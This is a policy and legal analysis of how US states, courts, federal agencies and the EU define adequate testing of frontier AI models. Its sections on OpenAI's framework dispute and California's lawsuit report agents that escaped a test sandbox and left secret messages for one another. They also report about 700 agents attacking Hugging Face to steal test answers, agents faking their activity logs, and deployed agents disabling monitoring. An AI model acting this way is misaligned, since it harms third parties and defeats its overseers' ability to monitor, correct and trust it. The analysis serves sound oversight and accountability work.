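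New York did keep one important addition, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* authorises this office to adopt rules "as needed" to implement the law. The office could plausibly use this power to define the phrase "in detail", for example by requiring every framework to state how long testers get and which attackers they imitate.

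Its power to require a minimum amount of testing is more doubtful. The statute mentions additional reporting and publication requirements, such as providing information after an incident, and a developer could argue that rules on the tests themselves would go beyond implementing the law. Still, this is the only agency in the three states with a clear power to define the framework duty more precisely.

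The office also has more control over routine matters than its Californian counterpart. A developer needs the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must pay a share of the office's costs. The statement works as a register rather than a safety licence, since it identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts but contains no test results.

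### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. METR (2026) found it broadly similar to California's law, with a few additions, the most important being a compulsory annual audit. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor writes and signs a report on whether the company "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework. The report must explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and describe how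 the auditor reached its conclusions. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

State officials also get the redacted version, so they might see an auditor's conclusion without the evidence behind it, much as the public does with METR's reviews of Anthropic.

An auditor and a developer cannot own stakes in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on its findings. But an auditor may still earn most of its income from one client. The Illinois law also calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Brundage and colleagues found that detailed criteria for frontier AI are still missing, so the auditing profession has until 2028 to develop them.

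NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits will confirm whether companies comply "with their own standards". Where a framework is vague, the auditor will therefore interpret it before the Attorney General or a court does. The Illinois General Assembly set a penalty for failing to have an audit, but no separate penalty for a bad one. But a published finding that a company had departed from its framework would give the Attorney General much of the evidence for a case.

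### Do these laws reward vague promises?

One objection is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose one developer's framework guarantees outside testers 20 business days and another's guarantees "an appropriate period". The first company breaks the law if it allows 17 days, while the second can allow three and argue that three were appropriate. The first has tested far more thoroughly, yet it would have good reason to delete the number from the next version of its framework.

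The existing frameworks don't show whether this is happening. Anthropic dropped its numerical requirements for elicitation almost a year before SB 53 passed. But the penalties give it one more reason not to restore them.

Defenders of the law can reply that even a vague framework creates evidence. Brookings acknowledges that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do, but sees value in holding all of them to it. Once every large developer has to publish a framework, outsiders can compare them, notice which company avoids commitments, and ask why a commitment disappeared. The summaries published with each new model then show how the company used its discretion. If it gave outside testers three days and honestly summarised their role, customers could judge whether that was long enough.

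This reply is more convincing about honesty than about the quality of testing. Publication makes it riskier for a company to lie about its testing or drop a test it has promised. It puts much less pressure on a company that openly promises little, unless customers or investors care. A state could weaken the incentive to be vague by requiring developers to include certain figures in every framework, such as the time and computing power set aside for elicitation, while letting them choose the amounts. New York's office may already have the power to do this. A company could still choose a low number, but everyone could see it.

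### Trust, and the means to verify

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, offers the fullest defence of the Californian approach. Policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

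Ziosi and colleagues think California's statute leaves the people who implement it to decide how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover, and how to sort through incident reports. They count the level of detail among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They call the law a first step and want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

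They are right to ask for this, because California officials can do little to verify what companies tell them. The officials receive incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and complaints from employees. SB 53 does not let them test a model or appoint someone else to test it, both of which the European Commission may do. Nor does the law require outside evaluation; a company only has to describe how it uses such evaluation. Officials can compare a company's documents with one another much more easily than with the model. Illinois has gone further by making companies hire an auditor, who checks compliance but does not have to repeat any tests.

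Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in what counts as adequate testing. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, from the writing group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. The report discloses all three moves and explains that the work came first. The moves are a reason to look closely at the decision to trust companies to design their own safeguards. They give less reason to doubt the call for stronger verification, which would place more demands on Anthropic and OpenAI.

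### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

An early test of the reporting rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. State officials concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The reason is the definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm on the catastrophic scale. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company does not qualify on its own, and in this case nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.

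On 21 August OpenAI asked California to change SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that it was the first major developer to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

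The amendment would fill a gap, since a model can do damage before its developer has finished testing it. But the high threshold for harm was probably a bigger obstacle in July than the stage of development. SB 53's definition of an incident is not limited to released models, and the reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. OpenAI's narrow definition would lower the threshold mainly for hacking. If a model under test had helped an employee with dangerous biology, for example, the company might still have nothing to report.

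State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's 2026 deadline for passing bills, which left very little time for an amendment. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure, which suggests that lawmakers had not made the change. The new legislature convenes on 7 December.

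## What have disputes over testing duties shown so far?

A watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 little more than a month after the law took effect. The dispute is over one row of a table in the company's Preparedness Framework, and no authority has publicly settled it. Later in 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack its models carried out during testing, and several non-profits sued five developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. These cases are all at an early stage, and no court has yet ruled on how much care a developer must take when testing a model.

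### One row of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the framework's "High" category for cyber risk, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, argued that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards to stop the model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. It said OpenAI appeared not to have added these misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model with High cyber capability also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not.

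The disputed row has a column for the threshold, one for the risk and one for the safeguards:

| Column | What OpenAI wrote | On the Midas Project's reading | On OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations | Crossing it triggers all the safeguards in the row | Crossing it is not enough to trigger the misalignment safeguards |
| Risk | More cyberattacks; also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model could get past OpenAI's own sandboxing and monitoring | This explains why the safeguards matter | This sets a condition for the misalignment safeguards |
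| Safeguards | Misalignment safeguards of a High standard "for large-scale internal deployment" | The column contains no exception for models without autonomy | The requirement applies only where the risk of escaping controls exists |

The wording favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI put the phrase about autonomy in the column on risk but not in the column on safeguards. The safeguards column includes other limits, such as the restriction to large-scale internal deployment, so a reader would expect a condition about autonomy there too if OpenAI had intended one. At least one outsider had read the row this way long before the dispute, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

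OpenAI's reading is still more plausible than its critics allow. The third column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard responds to a particular risk. Misalignment safeguards respond to the risk that a model will escape the company's controls, which OpenAI says depends on autonomy. A model that loses track of its task after a few minutes is much less likely to defeat a monitoring system, however good it is at finding software flaws.

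Another passage makes this reading harder to defend. In a separate table, under long-range autonomy, OpenAI promises a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High capabilities in any tracked category. If that promise covers every High model, GPT-5.3-Codex needed at least a report, whether or not it was autonomous. If it covers only models that are also autonomous, it already deals with the combination that OpenAI says the cyber row is about, and the cyber row adds little. OpenAI could answer that a report on safeguards differs from the safeguards themselves, but this seems a weak reason to write the condition twice.

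The definitions also overlap. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out enough actions in sequence to realise a High-level threat, "e.g., a cyberattack", without human direction. One way to reach the High cyber threshold is to automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model that did so would nearly meet the definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI's position is easier to defend if GPT-5.3-Codex qualified the other way, by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

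Even if OpenAI is right about the text, it had to show that the model lacked autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks. OpenAI therefore interpreted its own rule and then decided, using tests it considered imperfect, that the rule did not apply.

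The Midas Project's case also has a gap. The safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment, so a prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI's staff used the model widely without them. They probably did, since it is a coding model and OpenAI is a software company, but selling the model to customers doesn't prove it.

### Nobody has ruled

OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

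Calvin's point about timing is strong. SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so OpenAI could have added the words "with long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column with almost no effort. It explained itself in the safety report instead, which raised a further legal question. OpenAI arguably had to publish a modified framework if the explanation changed what the framework required, but not if it only clarified the existing meaning.

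California's Attorney General could have taken these questions to court. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. It has announced no case over GPT-5.3-Codex since, and for now OpenAI follows its own interpretation. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* later listed the release under the heading "Evading the rules", but the group cannot enforce that judgment.

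ARI had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In this case compliance was unusually easy to check, because anyone could compare the framework with the safety report, and a small non-profit did so within days. But no one with the authority to decide whether the developer complied has yet given the public an answer.

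### The attack on Hugging Face

That summer, while OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on experimental models, AI agents built on these models exploited a software flaw to escape the test environment and reach the internet. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 of them found a message board where agents were leaving secret messages for one another, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They were trying to steal the test answers, and they faked parts of their own activity logs.

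The attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets but not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It disclosed the incident on 21 July.

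METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Their August report therefore describes well what the agents did, but gives readers little help in deciding whether OpenAI had been careful enough.

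OpenAI was roughly following the testing norm for developers. It was testing unreleased models for a dangerous capability, which testers can measure better when a model has few safeguards. But removing safeguards makes containment far more important, and the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 focus on what testers should look for, so a developer could follow them closely and still run its tests in an insecure environment.

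State officials soon began to fill this gap. In a multistate letter to OpenAI on 4 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they complained that the company had "failed to confirm" that its supposedly isolated environment really was isolated. The complaint implies a much more specific standard for adequate testing than anything in the early commitments, which is that testers should check that a model with few safeguards can't escape before they give it hacking tasks.

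### California's case

On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He relies on two old and very general bodies of law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares.

Part of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is about how OpenAI ran its tests. Bonta alleges that the company knew its models could behave destructively, deliberately removed protections while experimenting with them, and used a "flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight". He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before it that agents had escaped and were misusing other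 people's systems.

He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by assuring it that the company tested models in secure environments and monitored them robustly, while failing to follow its own internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing, only 27 of which it had made public.

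The accusation of deception is probably easier to prove. A court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, without first deciding how much monitoring AI companies owe the public. If OpenAI promised constant oversight, it will have trouble explaining why it learned of a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim. Its best reply may be that its statements were more guarded than Bonta suggests.

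The nuisance claim is more ambitious because Bonta has to show interference with rights that many people share, not just harm to Hugging Face. He argues that almost anyone who relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk from the next loss of control. Courts are more used to applying nuisance law to things like polluted water and obstructed roads, and a judge may hesitate to extend it to a risk that has so far led to a limited number of break-ins.

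Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

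An injunction could matter more to OpenAI than any of these payments. If Bonta wins, a judge could order the company to isolate its test environments, monitor its agents or report incidents, and could punish it for disobeying. The order would bind only OpenAI, but other developers' lawyers would certainly read it.

### Where SB 53 fits

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not SB 53, even though Bonta is the official who enforces it. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework, although an internal policy may not be part of that framework.

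Bonta has good reasons not to build the case on SB 53. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under that law. Bonta could dispute this, because the agents faked parts of their activity logs and the reporting duty extends to some deception of a developer. But he would have to show, among other things, that the deception was evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow's statement covers only the duty to report incidents, so OpenAI could still have broken its framework or misled the public about it. However, SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk throughout, and OpenAI could answer any claim under it by arguing that a break-in at another technology company was too small to count, whereas unfair competition law has no such minimum.

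At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first large lawsuit over frontier model testing therefore rests mainly on laws written without AI in mind.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

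The two sides disagree about how forthcoming OpenAI has been. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company answered with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted descriptions of selected incidents. But Bonta also draws on OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that the complaint cites the company's October disclosure that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

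This could make developers more reluctant to publish bad news, since what they disclose may be cited in a complaint. But Bonta is also attacking OpenAI for what it left out, so saying nothing would not protect a company either.

The suit was filed less than three weeks ago. Bonta's allegations are unproven, and the court has not decided whether either legal theory applies to the facts.

### How a court might decide what care was due

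California has not sued for negligence, so reasonable care is not the formal test for either claim, but it is still likely to matter. A judge deciding whether OpenAI's testing interfered unreasonably with public rights would want to know which precautions were available and how much they would have cost.

Pusateri's remark about other laboratories hints at one defence, that OpenAI was no more careless than anyone else. A federal appeals court rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a well-known American case about two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast. In 1928 the tugs ran into a gale off New Jersey and two barges sank. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway because a receiver was cheap, reliable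 and plainly useful. He reasoned that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device, so "courts must in the end say what is required".

The case does not bind California courts, but the state's standard jury instructions treat custom in much the same way, as a factor to consider but not a decisive one. Evidence about other developers would therefore help OpenAI but not decide the matter. Anthropic's models also got into real systems during tests, and Anthropic found the first three incidents only by searching old transcripts. A judge could conclude that nobody in the industry yet knew how to prevent this, or that the whole industry was careless.

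Hand later suggested a way to tell the difference. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he wrote that a precaution is due when its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose, for illustration, that checking the isolation of a test environment costs $200,000 in staff time, and that skipping the check creates a 2% chance of a break-in causing $50 million in damage. The expected loss is $1 million, so the company should make the check. Courts rarely have such precise numbers, and the parties here would strongly dispute P. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", which suggests a low probability in advance, while Bonta points to weeks of warning signs.

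Some of the precautions look like Hand's radios. OpenAI now reports that it monitors its Astra model for risky actions in all agentic uses, including training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts the model. That suggests such monitoring is practical. But California's evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using later improvements to prove earlier fault, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. Bonta could still use the improvements for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if OpenAI denied that it was.

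A judge could also look at OpenAI's own policies and the Frontier Model Forum's guidance. Neither would be binding, but a company that ignored its own rule about monitoring would have to explain why the rule was unnecessary. SB 53's non-binding findings, as published by AGORA, call for due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Bonta could cite that as a sign of what legislators expected.

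A ruling in California's suit would give developers some guidance on how to contain a model during testing. It would give much less on how many hours of red-teaming to do before a release, because the suit is about harm that the tests caused, and no one alleges that OpenAI tested too little.

### The FTC's demands

The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

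The FTC has demanded documents but has announced no finding against either company. It is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which is similar to the law Bonta is using in California. If it brought a deception case, it could hold a company to its public claims about testing without first writing a testing standard.

### A suit against the whole industry

Four days before Bonta sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other non-profits filed a broader case in the same court. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The plaintiffs want an injunction against further development of the most advanced models.

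They allege that the companies' models have already broken the law without human direction, for example by gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and submitting a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the companies' leaders on the dangers, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Their central claim is that the companies don't understand their systems well enough and can't reliably control them. If so, no amount of testing before release would be adequate.

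The court has not decided any of this. Unlike Bonta, the plaintiffs are private parties, who can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if the practice has cost them money or property. An organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it had to divert staff and resources in response, but a non-profit may find it hard to prove that the training of a frontier model affected its budget.

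The non-profits are also asking the court to go further than Hand did. He faulted the tug's owner for not having a cheap device that other tugs already used. The non-profits say that no reliable method of control exists, so the only precaution left is to stop. A judge would have to weigh that precaution against what the companies and their users would lose.

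## Which reading prevails when interpreters disagree?

A court may eventually decide whether one company tested carefully enough, but a developer planning a launch must deal with a dozen interpreters at once. No rule ranks them all. A federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, and a voluntary promise doesn't exempt a company from either. American and European law apply side by side. If two readings differ only in strictness, a company can satisfy both by meeting the stricter one. In practice, the prevailing reading is usually the strictest one that someone can enforce in a market the company wants to keep.

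### One test record, many readers

In this hypothetical example, Larkspur, an American company with annual revenue of $2 billion, wants to launch a model in the United States and the EU in mid-January 2027. It used 3 × 10^26 operations to train the model, which is above both the EU and the state thresholds. The model scored higher on cyber benchmarks than any earlier Larkspur model and broke into a simulated company network in six of ten attempts.

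Larkspur's own staff ran all the capability tests. An outside firm had the model for five business days, which was long enough to probe the safeguards but not to run capability tests of its own. In its framework, Larkspur promises "significant effort" on elicitation and outside testing "where appropriate". The company has signed the EU's code and made the same promises as the signatories of the White House accord.

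Larkspur's chief executive would ask whether the model had crossed the company's cyber threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient. The chief executive could then accept the record as it stands. The safety team might object, but only the board could overrule the decision.

Anyone applying the Frontier Model Forum's guidance would ask whether staff had tested a version that rarely refuses requests, but the Forum would not rule on the answer. An auditor would want the test logs and might rerun some of the tests. The auditor could report that a week was too short, but Larkspur could still launch. UK AISI and CAISI could report the same problem, since five days would not allow full expert red-teaming.

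If Larkspur volunteered for a federal review, the NSA would compare the model with its classified threshold, and the government could have up to 30 days' access. The model could not fail the review, but if officials were alarmed, the Commerce Department could impose export controls, as it did on Anthropic's models in June. The accord would add little at this point, because Larkspur would have until the end of January to adopt minimum standards that it wrote itself.

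The European AI Office would have the clearest grounds for objecting. The code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period, and outside evaluators need adequate time too. Larkspur could not claim that the new model was "similarly safe" to an older one, because the new model's cyber scores were higher. It would have to argue that five days were adequate, or show that it had searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The AI Office could demand more information, test the model itself, require safeguards or restrict sales. The maximum fine would be $60 million, or 3% of revenue. These measures could all come after the launch, because Larkspur's report is not due until the model goes on the market.

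California's Attorney General would compare the record with Larkspur's framework and have to show that more outside testing had been "appropriate". A successful case would cost Larkspur at most $1 million per violation. New York could also ask whether the framework described the company's use of outsiders "in detail". Illinois would have less to examine, because its framework and audit duties don't start until 2028.

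Other states could object as well. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their laws on unfair and deceptive practices. Their core allegation, as Zweifel-Keegan summarises it in *A view from DC*, is that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up safety testing. The suits appear to centre on children's safety online, but an attorney general could use the same kind of law against Larkspur if it advertised "rigorous independent testing" based on five days of testing.

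Larkspur could therefore launch on schedule even if several expert bodies thought its testing was inadequate. A cautious company would give the outside evaluators another 15 business days, which would greatly strengthen its position in the EU without breaking any American rule. A company racing a competitor might launch in the United States first and finish the testing before its European launch. American customers would then be using the model before its testing had met the stricter standard.

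### How binding each reading is

The table rates each interpreter on Abbott and colleagues' three dimensions. Precision here refers only to how much testing is enough, so a law with exact filing deadlines can still score low. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Interpreter | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, through their own frameworks | Low | Medium | Low | Without state law the frameworks are voluntary, and company leaders interpret them |
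| Frontier Model Forum | Low | Medium | Low | It gives detailed advice on methods but mostly describes what developers "may" do |
| ISO and NIST | Low | Low | Low | Their standards are voluntary, and none fixes an amount of elicitation |
| Auditors | Low | Low | Medium | They have no accepted criteria, so much depends on their own judgement |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Low | Low | Low | Developers can decline the tests and ignore the findings |
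| NSA, under the June 2026 order | Low | Unknown | Medium | Its director decides which models are covered, using a secret threshold, but cannot fail one |
| White House accord | Low | Low | Low | Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies write the standards |
| EU AI Office | High | Medium | High | It enforces a statute and can test, fine or recall, though companies choose their risk tiers |
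| California | Medium | Low | Medium | Developers must follow frameworks they write themselves, and only the Attorney General can seek penalties |
| New York | Medium | Low | High | The duty resembles California's, but a new office can make rules |
| Illinois | Medium | Low | Medium | An outside auditor will check compliance from 2028 |
| Courts, under general law | High | Low | High | A judgment binds the parties, but no court has yet ruled on how much care testing requires |

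No interpreter scores high on precision, and even the EU's 20 business days are only an example. So when interpreters disagree about Larkspur's five days, they are mostly filling gaps in their own rules, and those rules rarely contradict each other.

### When federal law displaces state law

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress can override state laws expressly or by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law. A state law also gives way if it conflicts with federal law. Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the two conflict when it is impossible to comply with both. Courts also find a conflict if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

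Suppose Congress required 10 days of outside testing and New York required 20. Larkspur could obey both by allowing 20. A court would probably uphold New York's rule unless Congress had meant 10 days as a maximum rather than a minimum, or the longer period undermined the federal law's purpose.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025 to try to put pressure on state AI laws without Congress. An executive order instructs federal officials, so it cannot cancel a state law. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) points out that the Constitution gives the president no such power and Congress has not delegated it to him.

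The order told officials to look for other ways to weaken state laws. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) describes the main ones. The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and agencies were to look for grants they could withhold from the states that passed them. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal transparency standard that would override state ones. That standard could threaten SB 53 directly, but the commission would need authority from Congress to impose it.

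A leaked draft of the order had criticised SB 53 by name. The final version did not, and Bullock lowered his estimate of the chance that officials would target the law from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

The task force is expected to argue that state AI laws burden trade between states too heavily, but Bullock thinks this argument is weak. In 2023 the Supreme Court held in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* that state laws burdening such trade are generally valid unless they deliberately favour the state's own businesses. SB 53 treats Californian and other developers alike. Opponents of state AI laws prefer a 1970 case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, about an Arizona rule that effectively made a grower pack its cantaloupes in the state. Under *Pike*, courts consider whether a law's burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But the court in *Pike*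 treated safety laws differently, and to strike down SB 53 on this basis, a judge would have to decide that publishing a safety framework does too little good, which is normally a question for legislators.

Withholding grants could be more effective, though not against the states with testing laws. Bullock estimates that more than $21 billion of a $42.45 billion broadband programme could be at stake. Poorer rural states may need that money, but California and New York can more easily do without it.

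Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court* cites an earlier case in which a federal official tried to override a state by reinterpreting a vague federal phrase. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to some dying patients. In 2001 the US Attorney General declared that prescribing drugs for this use was not a "legitimate medical purpose" under federal drug rules. The Supreme Court ruled against the government in 2006 because Congress had not given him the authority to decide that question for the whole country. A federal official who announced that one week of outside testing was enough would face the same objection.

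### The litigation so far

There is no sign yet of a lawsuit against SB 53 or its counterparts in New York and Illinois. The closest recent case concerns Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, arguing that the ban violated freedom of speech, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that on 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

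The ruling therefore reveals little about how much states may regulate AI. A free speech challenge to SB 53 would also raise the different question of whether California can make companies publish information about their testing.

The executive order has not stopped states from legislating. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that six months after Trump's warning, states were increasingly doing what he had warned them against. Colorado repealed its law on algorithmic discrimination, but *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) found that a federal proposal in July still targeted the repealed law.

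### What Congress might do

Congress could settle the matter and has come close to acting several times. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it (Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025)). In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations that included "targeted" pre-emption. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the recommendations are not binding either.

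Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of the Great American AI Act would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Lori Trahan (2026) cited California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data as an example of such a law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could also cover all three states' frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft applied to developers with revenue above $500 million. The draft would therefore have covered Larkspur.

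LawAI, a legal research group, called this proposal the best attempt yet at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted Congress to override fewer state laws and give federal officials somewhat stronger powers. That combination is sensible, because if a federal law removed state attorneys general as enforcers and gave no one else similar powers, developers would again be left to interpret their own frameworks.

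The sponsors partly did this in July with the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the pre-emption. According to Capitol Releases, which republishes congressional press releases, the bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Office of Jay Obernolte says the bill would identify those developers partly by their spending on AI research and development. Under the bill, Larkspur would need an audit well before Illinois required one.

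In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If the bill passed, a federal official could stop Larkspur's launch, which nobody in the three states can do.

Congress has passed none of these proposals, so the state laws remain in force. The White House accord doesn't change this, because a company cannot escape a legal duty by making a different promise to the president. Larkspur could still cite its cooperation with a federal review in court as evidence that it took care, but a secret review would be weak evidence.

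### Why US approval does not answer an EU duty

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a covered model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick spoke of approving Fable 5, he was describing a decision under American export law. That decision allowed Anthropic to offer the model abroad again, but it did not establish that the company had met Article 55. Likewise, a favourable opinion from the AI Office would not protect a company from California's Attorney General.

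Governments can agree to accept each other's tests. Since 1998 the EU and the United States have done so for some products, such as telecommunications equipment. Under that agreement, an approved American laboratory can test a product for the European market, but it has to test against European rules. A similar agreement for AI could let CAISI's staff evaluate models for the AI Office, but it would not let them decide how much risk Europeans should accept.

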